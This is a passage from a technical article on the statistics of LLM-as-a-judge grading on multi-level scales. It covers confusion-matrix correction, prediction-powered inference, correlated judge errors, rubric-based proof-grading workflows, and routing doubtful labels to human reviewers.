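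The labels fit both explanations perfectly, and the explanations disagree about which model is better. (A judge with no errors is equally unlikely to give the lowest score to middle and high answers, so it only just meets the second assumption. A judge with very small errors meets it fully and gives the same order.)

Merging three categories into pass and fail after the judge has graded doesn't guarantee the result for two-level scales. That result requires the judge to pass the same share of failing answers for every model. The judge that errs upward passes 2% of model C's failing answers and 39% of model D's, because nearly all of model D's failing answers belong to the middle category.

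### When the order is safe anyway

The theorem shows only that some rankings on graded scales are unrecoverable. To find out how fragile real rankings are, Vossler and colleagues used a statistical model in which they could vary how much a judge's behaviour differs between the models it grades. They compared the rankings when the judge behaved the same way for every model with the rankings when its behaviour differed greatly between models.

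The correlation between the two rankings was above 0.95 on three benchmarks (GPQA, MTBench and SummEval). It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems with answers marked as correct, partly correct or incorrect. It was lowest, at 0.77, on MMLU-Pro, where answers are either right or wrong. MTBench and SummEval use scales with several levels, so the number of levels alone doesn't determine how fragile a ranking is.

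The spacing of the models matters too. On MTBench they fall into clear tiers, while on Omni-MATH many have similar score distributions, so small changes in the assumed error rates reorder them. Ordinary margins of error don't reflect this. Intervals meant to contain a model's true rank 95% of the time did so for only 37% of the 19 models on Omni-MATH when they allowed for sampling alone. Allowing for uncertainty about the judge raised that to 74%. (The "true" ranks there came from a judge that had the reference answers, so they may contain errors as well.)

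### Correcting the totals

With some reference labels, a researcher can try to undo the judge's errors:

1. People label a sample of answers, and the researcher uses it to estimate the judge's confusion matrix.
2. The judge labels the full set, which gives the reported shares.
3. The researcher solves for the true shares that would produce those reports.

The judge's reported shares **r** and the true shares **t** are related by **r** = *M* **t**, where each column of *M* gives the judge's probability of assigning each label to an item from one true category. Solving for the true shares gives **t** = *M*⁻¹**r**. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies this to LLM judges, building on a 1978 formula for medical screening tests. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the same equation for machine-learning classifiers.

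For the balanced judge, the true shares can be calculated by hand. Its reported middle share is 0.08 plus 0.37 times the true one, so the true middle share is (0.191 − 0.08)/0.37 = 0.30. The judge labels 30% of middle answers low, so they account for 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the 0.544 that it labelled low. The remaining 0.454 comes from low and high answers, which together make up 70% of the set. The judge labels 90% of low answers and 2% of high answers low, so if *L* is the true low share, 0.90*L* + 0.02(0.70 − *L*) = 0.454, which gives *L* = 0.50.

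Dividing by 0.37 also magnifies every error in the inputs by a factor of 2.7. Suppose people label 300 answers drawn at random from the same set, and the judge labels so many that its shares have almost no sampling error. The corrected middle share then has a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points. Counting the middle answers among the 300, without the judge, would give a margin of about ±5 points. The judge's recall on the middle category would have to reach nearly 80%, with the other two rows unchanged, for the correction to be more precise than the count.

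Real judges can have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. The corrected estimate did not have a smaller variance than an estimate from the human labels alone for any of the seven, although it did for GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark.

The paper also simulates a six-level scale for reviewing 1,000 conference papers, with a judge that favours the middle levels. Averaged over ten runs, the correction brought most counts much closer to the truth. The "weak accept" count fell from 312 to 265, when the true number was 250. But the "weak reject" count fell from 322 to 280, about as far below the true number of 300 as it had been above it. The reported standard error implies that this corrected count varied by about 37 papers between runs, so a researcher who ran the correction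 once could easily get a count further from the truth than the raw one.

A corrected share therefore needs an interval that accounts for errors in both the matrix and the reported shares. The most flexible method is to resample the human-labelled and judge-labelled answers separately, many times, and repeat the correction each time. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) instead carries the uncertainty through each step of solving the equations. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) treats the equations as constraints and gets provably tighter results.

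### Why a collapsed middle defeats the correction

Suppose a judge labels middle answers low 46% of the time, middle 8% and high 46%. This row is the average of the balanced judge's rows for low and high answers. A set of 100 middle answers would then get the same mix of labels as a set of 50 low and 50 high ones, so no calculation from that mix can tell the two sets apart. The matrix has no inverse, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats an invertible matrix as the condition for recovering the true shares.

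A judge that tends to label middle answers as low or high approaches this point gradually. The table keeps the balanced judge's rows for low and high answers and varies its recall on the middle category. As before, there are 300 human labels, and 30% of answers truly belong in the middle category.

| Recall on middle answers | Errors multiplied by | Margin on the corrected middle share |
|---|---|---|
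| 60% | 1.9 | ±8 points |
| 45% | 2.7 | ±11 points |
| 30% | 4.5 | ±17 points |
| 15% | 14 | about ±50 points |
| 8% | no limit | no estimate |

ProofAutoGrader correctly labelled 8% of Almost proofs, so correcting its category shares might well be useless. The published counts aren't enough to tell, because they don't show how often it gave the Almost label to proofs in other categories.

Even when the judge's confusion matrix has no inverse, the researcher may still be able to recover the mean score, though not the share of answers in each category. This works when the judge labels middle answers as it would label an equal mix of low and high answers, because that mix has the same mean score as the middle answers. With any other mix, the researcher can't recover the mean either.

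### Why one model's matrix may not fit another

The correction assumes that the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on the new answers as on the labelled ones. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* derives this from a stronger condition, that the items within each category are alike in both sets and only the proportions of the categories differ. Answers from two models can easily violate that condition, because a middle category covers a range of quality and each model's answers may fall in a different part of it.

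In the earlier noise model, with categories of width 1 and noise of 0.4, suppose that model E's middle answers all lie 0.1 below the upper cut point and model F's all lie 0.1 above the lower one. The judge calls 40% of E's middle answers high and 1% low, and it calls 1% of F's high and 40% low. The judge's confusion matrix therefore differs between the two models, even though its noise and cut points are the same.

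Suppose 40% of each model's answers are low, 40% are middle and 20% are high. The judge labels 90% of the low and high answers correctly and labels the other 10% as middle. A researcher estimates one confusion matrix from a sample with equal numbers of answers from each model, then uses it to correct both models' results.

| Mean score | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| From the judge's labels | 0.98 | 0.66 |
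| After the shared correction | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The correction widens a gap that shouldn't exist, and the corrected shares look perfectly plausible. (E's middle answers really are better than F's, so the judge is picking up a real difference. But the correction is supposed to recover scores on the three-level scale, where the models are equal.)

The matrix can also change from model to model in other ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The paper recommends calibrating each model-judge pair separately.

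*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much damage a shared correction can do. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions as correct or incorrect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correction divides by *J*, which is the judge's recall on correct answers plus its recall on incorrect ones, minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

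The next table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

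In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, with an interval that firmly excluded the true value. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence but were too imprecise to be useful. The difference in *J* was a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. That difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two nearly equal models.

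### Prediction-powered inference

A different method corrects the total directly, without estimating a matrix. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the machine's labels on the large set and subtract its average error on a sample that people have labelled:

estimate = (judge's average on the full set) − (average of judge's label minus human label on the sample).

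The middle share can be estimated by counting each label as 1 if it's "middle" and 0 otherwise, then subtracting the judge's average error from its average label. In a sample that matches the full set, the balanced judge labels 19.1% of answers middle and people label 30% middle, so its average error is −10.9 points. Subtracting that from 19.1% gives 30%. This requires no inversion, so it works even if the judge's middle category has collapsed completely. The estimate is also unbiased for samples of any size, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes-or-no verdicts.

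A more accurate judge contributes more. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the help of an image classifier and 449 without it. A judge that often mislabels middle answers helps far less in estimating their share. The table uses human labels for 300 randomly chosen answers and a very large set of judge labels. The *collapsed judge* labels middle answers low 46% of the time, middle 8% and high 46%.

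| Method | Margin, balanced judge | Margin, collapsed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.2 points | ±5.2 points |
| Inverting the matrix | ±11 points | no estimate |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points | ±5.2 points |

PPI++, a later version of PPI, gives the judge's labels less weight when they carry less information. With the balanced judge, it improves the estimate as much as about 70 extra human labels would. It gives the collapsed judge no weight and uses only the human labels. This weighting also makes PPI++ safer for comparing models. In Fiedler's maths comparison, its estimate was −0.9 points, with an interval that contained the true difference. In biology, its estimate had the right sign but was too large, at +14.9 points with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, when the true difference was 4.8.

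### What each correction assumes when prevalence shifts

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the sample and in the full set. This assumption fails if the mix of categories changes, even if the judge behaves as before. Suppose the human labels come from the old set, with 30% middle answers, and a new set has 20% low, 60% middle and 20% high. The balanced judge reports 30.2% middle. Adding the old correction of 10.9 points gives 41.1%, which is far too low. Inverting the matrix gives (0.302 − 0.08)/0.37 = 60%, which is correct.

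The matrix method can handle a change in the mix of categories, as long as the judge's error rates within each category stay the same. If a researcher can label a fresh random sample from every model and every new set, PPI++ is usually the better choice. If the labels have to come from older data, only the matrix method allows for a change in the mix, but its assumption of constant error rates is especially likely to fail for middle categories.

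Angelopoulos and colleagues counted plankton in images from 2014 using human labels from 2013. They used an extension of prediction-powered inference that handles shifts in prevalence, and it also relies on the confusion matrix. Fiedler shows that PPI++ relies on the matrix too if a researcher reuses one model's labels for another. PPI++ then has to divide by *J* to remain unbiased, and for yes-or-no verdicts it becomes identical to the matrix correction.

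### Agreement among judges

Some researchers check a judge against other judges rather than against people. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between pairs of judges and cites this agreement as support for its judging method. But in two of the three pairs, one judge scored about 0.12 points higher than the other on average, so at least one judge in each of those pairs must be biased despite the correlation.

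Judges often make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of those shared mistakes, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

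A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they gave as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21, which made ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models in the study, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

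In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven collections with ordered levels. For the ELLIPSE essays, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. Shared severity and noise in the human labels could each explain some of that gap. Across the whole study, when Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors.

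Judges can agree on the wrong label even when their errors are independent. Suppose three copies of the upward judge grade a middle answer, and each has a 50% chance of labelling it high, 40% middle and 10% low. All three choose high 12.5% of the time, middle 6.4% and low 0.1%. So when all three agree on a middle answer, they are wrong about two-thirds of the time. With nine copies, unanimous verdicts are much rarer, and 88% of them are wrong.

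## Changing the scale, the rubric or the procedure

Adding copies of a judge doesn't help if they all err in the same direction, and statistical correction fixes the totals but not the label on each item. To get better labels, a researcher has to change the scale, the material the judge reads, or how it arrives at a grade.

### Merging categories

The easiest change is to merge two neighbouring categories. This removes the cut point between them and all errors between the two, whatever their cause.

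Merging Incorrect with Partial and Almost with Correct in ProofAutoGrader's confusion matrix would raise accuracy from 56% to between 80% and 90% without improving the judge, because the 137 Partial proofs graded as Incorrect and the 98 Almost proofs graded as Correct would no longer count as errors. The accuracy is a range because the published counts don't show where all the other errors went. The judge would still misgrade proofs from the old middle categories, putting 31% of Almost proofs on the wrong side of the remaining boundary, compared with at most 8% of Correct ones.

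Merging also discards information, since a flawless proof now counts the same as one that earned 4 points. Losing some of it does little harm. Mahdavi and colleagues note, for example, that the choice between 6 and 7 points can depend on taste and the design of the rubric.

Yu and colleagues asked their four small models for yes-or-no relevance verdicts as well as grades from 0 to 3. Kappa was higher for the yes-or-no verdicts in every comparison (0.16 to 0.42, against 0.09 to 0.24 for the grades). But the models still wrongly accepted 19% to 45% of all passages and wrongly rejected only 2% to 11%, so the leniency remained at the single boundary between relevant and irrelevant.

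The models overrated fewer passages when the researchers collected four grades and merged them into two afterwards, possibly because the official cutoff lies between grades 1 and 2. A judge asked only whether a passage is relevant may also accept passages that are merely related to the query. A researcher who needs only two categories may therefore do better to collect the full scale and merge later, which also keeps the finer labels.

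### Yes-or-no checks before the grade

BetterGrader, the version of ProofAutoGrader that the system of Zhang and colleagues rewrote, keeps all four categories. The judge is still o4-mini, with the same reference solution and guidelines, but it now has to work in a fixed order:

1. List every milestone that earns partial credit under the guidelines.
2. Decide, yes or no, whether the proof achieves each one.
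3. If every answer is no, give 0 points and stop.
4. Otherwise, give 7 points if the proof is complete and rigorous, 6 if it has all the major ideas and only minor gaps, and 1 in all other cases.

| Result on the 1,000 proofs | ProofAutoGrader | BetterGrader |
|---|---|---|
| Almost proofs graded Almost | 13 | 43 |
| Almost proofs graded Correct | 98 | 70 |
| Almost proofs graded Incorrect | 27 | 18 |
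| Partial proofs graded Partial | 47 | 72 |
| Partial proofs graded Incorrect | 137 | 106 |
| Recall on Correct | 91.7% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 60.1% |
| Average error | 17.8% | 17.5% |

The two middle categories seem to have improved for different reasons. At the top of the scale, BetterGrader mostly moved the cut point between Almost and Correct. Its prompt forbids a 7 for any proof with a gap, however small, so it graded fewer Almost proofs as Correct, but it also graded 18 more Correct proofs below Correct. Under the noise model, the centres of Almost and Correct are 1.1 standard deviations apart for ProofAutoGrader and 1.2 for BetterGrader, so BetterGrader hardly distinguishes the two any better.

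At the bottom of the scale, BetterGrader graded 31 fewer Partial proofs as Incorrect, and its recall on Incorrect stayed at about 75%. Moving the cut point alone would have lowered that recall, so the milestone checks probably helped the judge recognise progress.

Recall is still only 27% on Almost and 30% on Partial, not far above the 25% expected from random labels. The average error hardly changed because most of the corrected grades had been off by only about one point.

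The prompt may discourage the judge from using the Almost label, because its list of expected shares puts Almost at about 6% of proofs when the true share is 16%. Successive revisions also added conflicting instructions, one to give no credit for 80% of a milestone and another to be more lenient when a proof substantially achieves one. The published comparison covers only the complete prompt, so it can't show how much each instruction contributed.

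The system developed the prompt using 200 proofs from the same benchmark, 100 to learn from and 100 to choose between versions. On another 100 unused proofs, accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%, a difference of three proofs. The full benchmark gives firmer evidence because 800 of its proofs were not used in development, and the rise from 13 to 43 is too large to be chance.

This kind of checking needs only one call to the model, though the reply is longer. It also needs guidelines that list the right milestones, because under this prompt a useful result earns no credit if the guidelines don't mention it.

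### Reference solutions and problem-specific rubrics

If no one has written such guidelines, a model can derive them from known solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues built a workflow called RefGrader that does this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in five steps, each a separate call:

1. Group known solutions to the problem by similarity.
2. Find the group closest to the proof under review.
3. Break the reference solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps within them.
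4. Divide seven points among the main steps and write rules for partial credit.
5. Find the proof's errors, including contradictions with the reference solution, and apply the rubric.

The researchers tried several versions. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of ("approachability"). Another gives points for reaching the reference solution's intermediate results or equivalent ones ("milestones"), and a hybrid combines the two. A three-step version shows the judge a similar solution but leaves out the rubric.

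| Version | MathArena: average error | MathArena: within one point | Shortlist: average error | Shortlist: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no reference | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Plain rubric | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| Approachability | 1.33 | 67% | 1.19 | 69% |
| Milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |
| Hybrid | 1.50 | 61% | 1.36 | 63% |

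On MathArena, a reference solution alone barely reduced the error, which was still larger than if every proof had been given the mean mark. Adding a plain rubric reduced the error by about a third, but the correlation with human marks rose only from 0.71 to 0.73. The rubric therefore seems to have corrected the level of the marks more than the judge's ranking of the proofs, as one would expect if the main problem was misplaced cut points.

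The difference is clearest at the low end of the scale. The single-call judge almost never gave fewer than 3 points, while the five-step versions scored weak proofs low enough that a simple threshold could separate most of them from the better ones.

The hybrid did worse than either method it combines. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the two methods conflict because the difficulty of an idea is specific to one approach, while different approaches can reach the same milestone.

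Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the proof under review, so a researcher can run them once per problem and store the results. Each further proof then takes two calls. This makes the workflow affordable for a contest with hundreds of entries, but much less so for questions that only one person answers. The workflow also needs reference solutions, which the researchers took from an online forum for contest mathematics.

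Extra material can make a weak judge grade worse. Ospanov and colleagues had models grade the 48 olympiad proofs with planted errors, with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without the two documents, no model's quadratic weighted kappa was above 0.53. With them, most models agreed more closely with the experts, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed less. The small models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

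### Using the probabilities behind a label

Before it prints a score, an LLM judge computes a probability for every score it could give. Most researchers keep only the most likely score (the mode). *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) proves that this can lose real differences between answers. For example, a judge might give one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. Both answers receive a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.2.

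TrustJudge asks the judge for a score on a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this reduced contradictions between scores and direct comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Part of the reduction may come from having fewer ties, because two equal scores count as a contradiction whenever the judge prefers one of the answers. The measure also covers only the judge's consistency with itself, not whether its judgments are correct.

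Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four judges identify which of two replies people preferred. Using the mean was more accurate than using the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, when the judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation first.

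| Judge | Mode | Mean | Mean, rounded to a whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |

Rounding removed more than half of the gain. Much of the mean's advantage came from breaking ties. The mode gave both replies the same score in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama.

This limits the benefit on a graded scale, where the mean has to become a label. Instead of rounding to the nearest category, a researcher with a sample of human labels can choose the cut points on the mean that best reproduce those labels, which also corrects for a lenient or severe judge. For example, if a judge's mean is typically 6.6 for Almost proofs and 6.9 for Correct ones, a cut at 6.75 may separate them, while rounding would turn both into a 7.

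The mean also doesn't distinguish confidence in a middle grade from uncertainty about the grade. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 has the same mean as one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. Keeping the spread of the probabilities along with the mean shows which case applies.

Written reasoning can make the probabilities less useful. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring, the spread of its scores on RewardBench fell by more than half, so the mean was usually close to the mode. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the mean was used as the score and 1.4 when the mode was used. Leaving it out would be risky for proofs, which a judge can hardly check without working through the steps.

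### Averaging repeated judgments

If a model's probabilities aren't available, running the judge several times gives a rough substitute. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Averaging the ratings can remove this noise.

Averaging runs can't remove errors that a judge repeats on every run, however. In the earlier model, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 category widths, and recall in the middle categories was 68%. If half of the noise variance comes from changes between runs, averaging 16 runs lowers the standard deviation to 0.29 and raises middle recall to 77%. Any number of further runs would add less than one percentage point.

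Averaging runs can make grading worse when a cut point is misplaced. Suppose a severe judge sets its top cut too high, so that a correct answer lies 0.2 below it. If all of the noise comes from changes between runs, a single run labels this answer correct 31% of the time. The average of 16 runs labels it correct only 2% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the random errors that sometimes lift a single run's score above the cut.

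The gains from repeated grading have been small. Ospanov and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 runs improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over a single run, though they had set the models to vary little between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from repeating any of their methods except the approachability version.

Averaging different procedures worked better. On the Shortlist proofs, the mean of four RefGrader versions correlated at 0.80 with the human marks, compared with 0.73 for the best single version, and the average error fell from 1.19 to 1.11 points. This may be because the procedures make different errors, some of which cancel out. However, the share of marks within one point of the human mark didn't improve (65%, against 69% for approachability alone).

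### Making a case for every grade

MABGrader, also by Ospanov and colleagues, uses repeated calls differently. The model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades, from 0 to 7, and then rates how fair each justification is on a scale of 1 to 5. This makes it consider middle grades it might never have proposed.

Rating all eight justifications many times would waste computation on hopeless grades. MABGrader therefore treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without spending too much on the others. It rates every grade once, and after that always picks the grade with the highest value of

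average rating + *c* √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

Here the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *t* is the current round number, *n* is the number of ratings the grade already has, and *c* controls how much to explore. The second term is large for grades with few ratings, so a promising grade gets rated again.

The researchers used *c* = 0.25 and 16 rounds. If the leading grade keeps getting 4 out of 5, a rival whose first rating was 3 will get a second rating, but one whose first rating was 2 won't. This concentrates computation on the contested grades, but one unlucky first rating can eliminate the correct grade.

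The next table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 runs of ProofGrader's prompt on the 48 proofs. Bias is the average number of points by which the judge's marks exceed the experts'.

| Judge | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
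| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a 26.4% gain in kappa and 14% less error. These figures match the average of the four models' relative gains, but the best judge's kappa didn't improve at all. The three lenient judges gained most, and much of their improvement came from losing their leniency.

A less lenient judge isn't always more precise. Kimi K2.5's bias nearly vanished, but its typical error (root mean square) fell only from 2.84 to 2.65 points, so its marks must have become more scattered. These results all come from only 48 proofs of six problems. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, as well as the eight justifications for each proof.

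### Sending doubtful items to people

People can correct the remaining errors if they know which items to check. The obvious approach is to let the judge abstain when it is unsure, or to review the labels to which it gave the lowest probability.

Low probability is a reasonable guide to noise but a poor guide to misplaced cut points. A judge is least certain near its own cut points, so if those are far enough from the rubric's, it may mislabel items near the rubric's cut points with full confidence. The relevance judges that Yu and colleagues tested were about as confident when wrong as when right. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the passages reversed a model's preference, the model gave both verdicts a probability above 95%.

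In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) looks for doubtful labels without using the judge's confidence. Two LLMs graded the difficulty of 10,004 English sentences on the six language levels from A1 to C2. A separate, much smaller model then turned each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that locates it in a space where similar texts lie close together.

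The method takes the two levels the judge used most often and averages the points for each. The line from the easier average to the harder one gives a direction of increasing difficulty. A sentence the judge labelled B2 should lie further along this direction than most sentences it labelled A2. If it lies among them instead, its label is suspect and a person reviews it.

The table compares this way of ranking the labels with ranking them by the judge's probability. Each figure is the chance that a label that differs from the human rater's is ranked as more doubtful than one that matches, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

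| Judge and human rater | Judge's probability | Embedding method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, rater A | 0.561 | 0.606 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, rater B | 0.558 | 0.547 |
| Qwen3-235B, rater A | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-235B, rater B | 0.539 | 0.537 |

Both signals are weak, and the embedding method was ahead only for rater A. But it was ahead in all four comparisons on a measure that gives more weight to the most suspicious labels. For GPT-OSS-120B, the 20 labels that the embedding method ranked most suspicious all disagreed with rater A's, compared with 16 of the 20 labels with the lowest probability. The embedding method also works on old labels whose probabilities weren't saved.

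The method can't detect a judge that is uniformly lenient or severe, because moving every label up or down one level leaves the sentences in the same order. Ehara also warns that it may not work for science and mathematics, where difficulty depends on things a general text embedding may not capture, such as prerequisite knowledge.

Reviewing every item that the judge puts in a middle category can raise accuracy, but it doesn't find the middle items that the judge missed. In the earlier 100-item example, the judge gave the middle label to about 12 items and was wrong about half of them, so reviewing all 12 would raise accuracy from 78% to 84%. Recall on the middle category would stay at 30%, because every corrected error would be a low or high item that the judge had called middle. The 14 middle items that the judge missed are among the 88 it labelled low or high. To find them, people also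 have to check end labels, including confident ones. If they picked those at random, about one in six would be a middle item.
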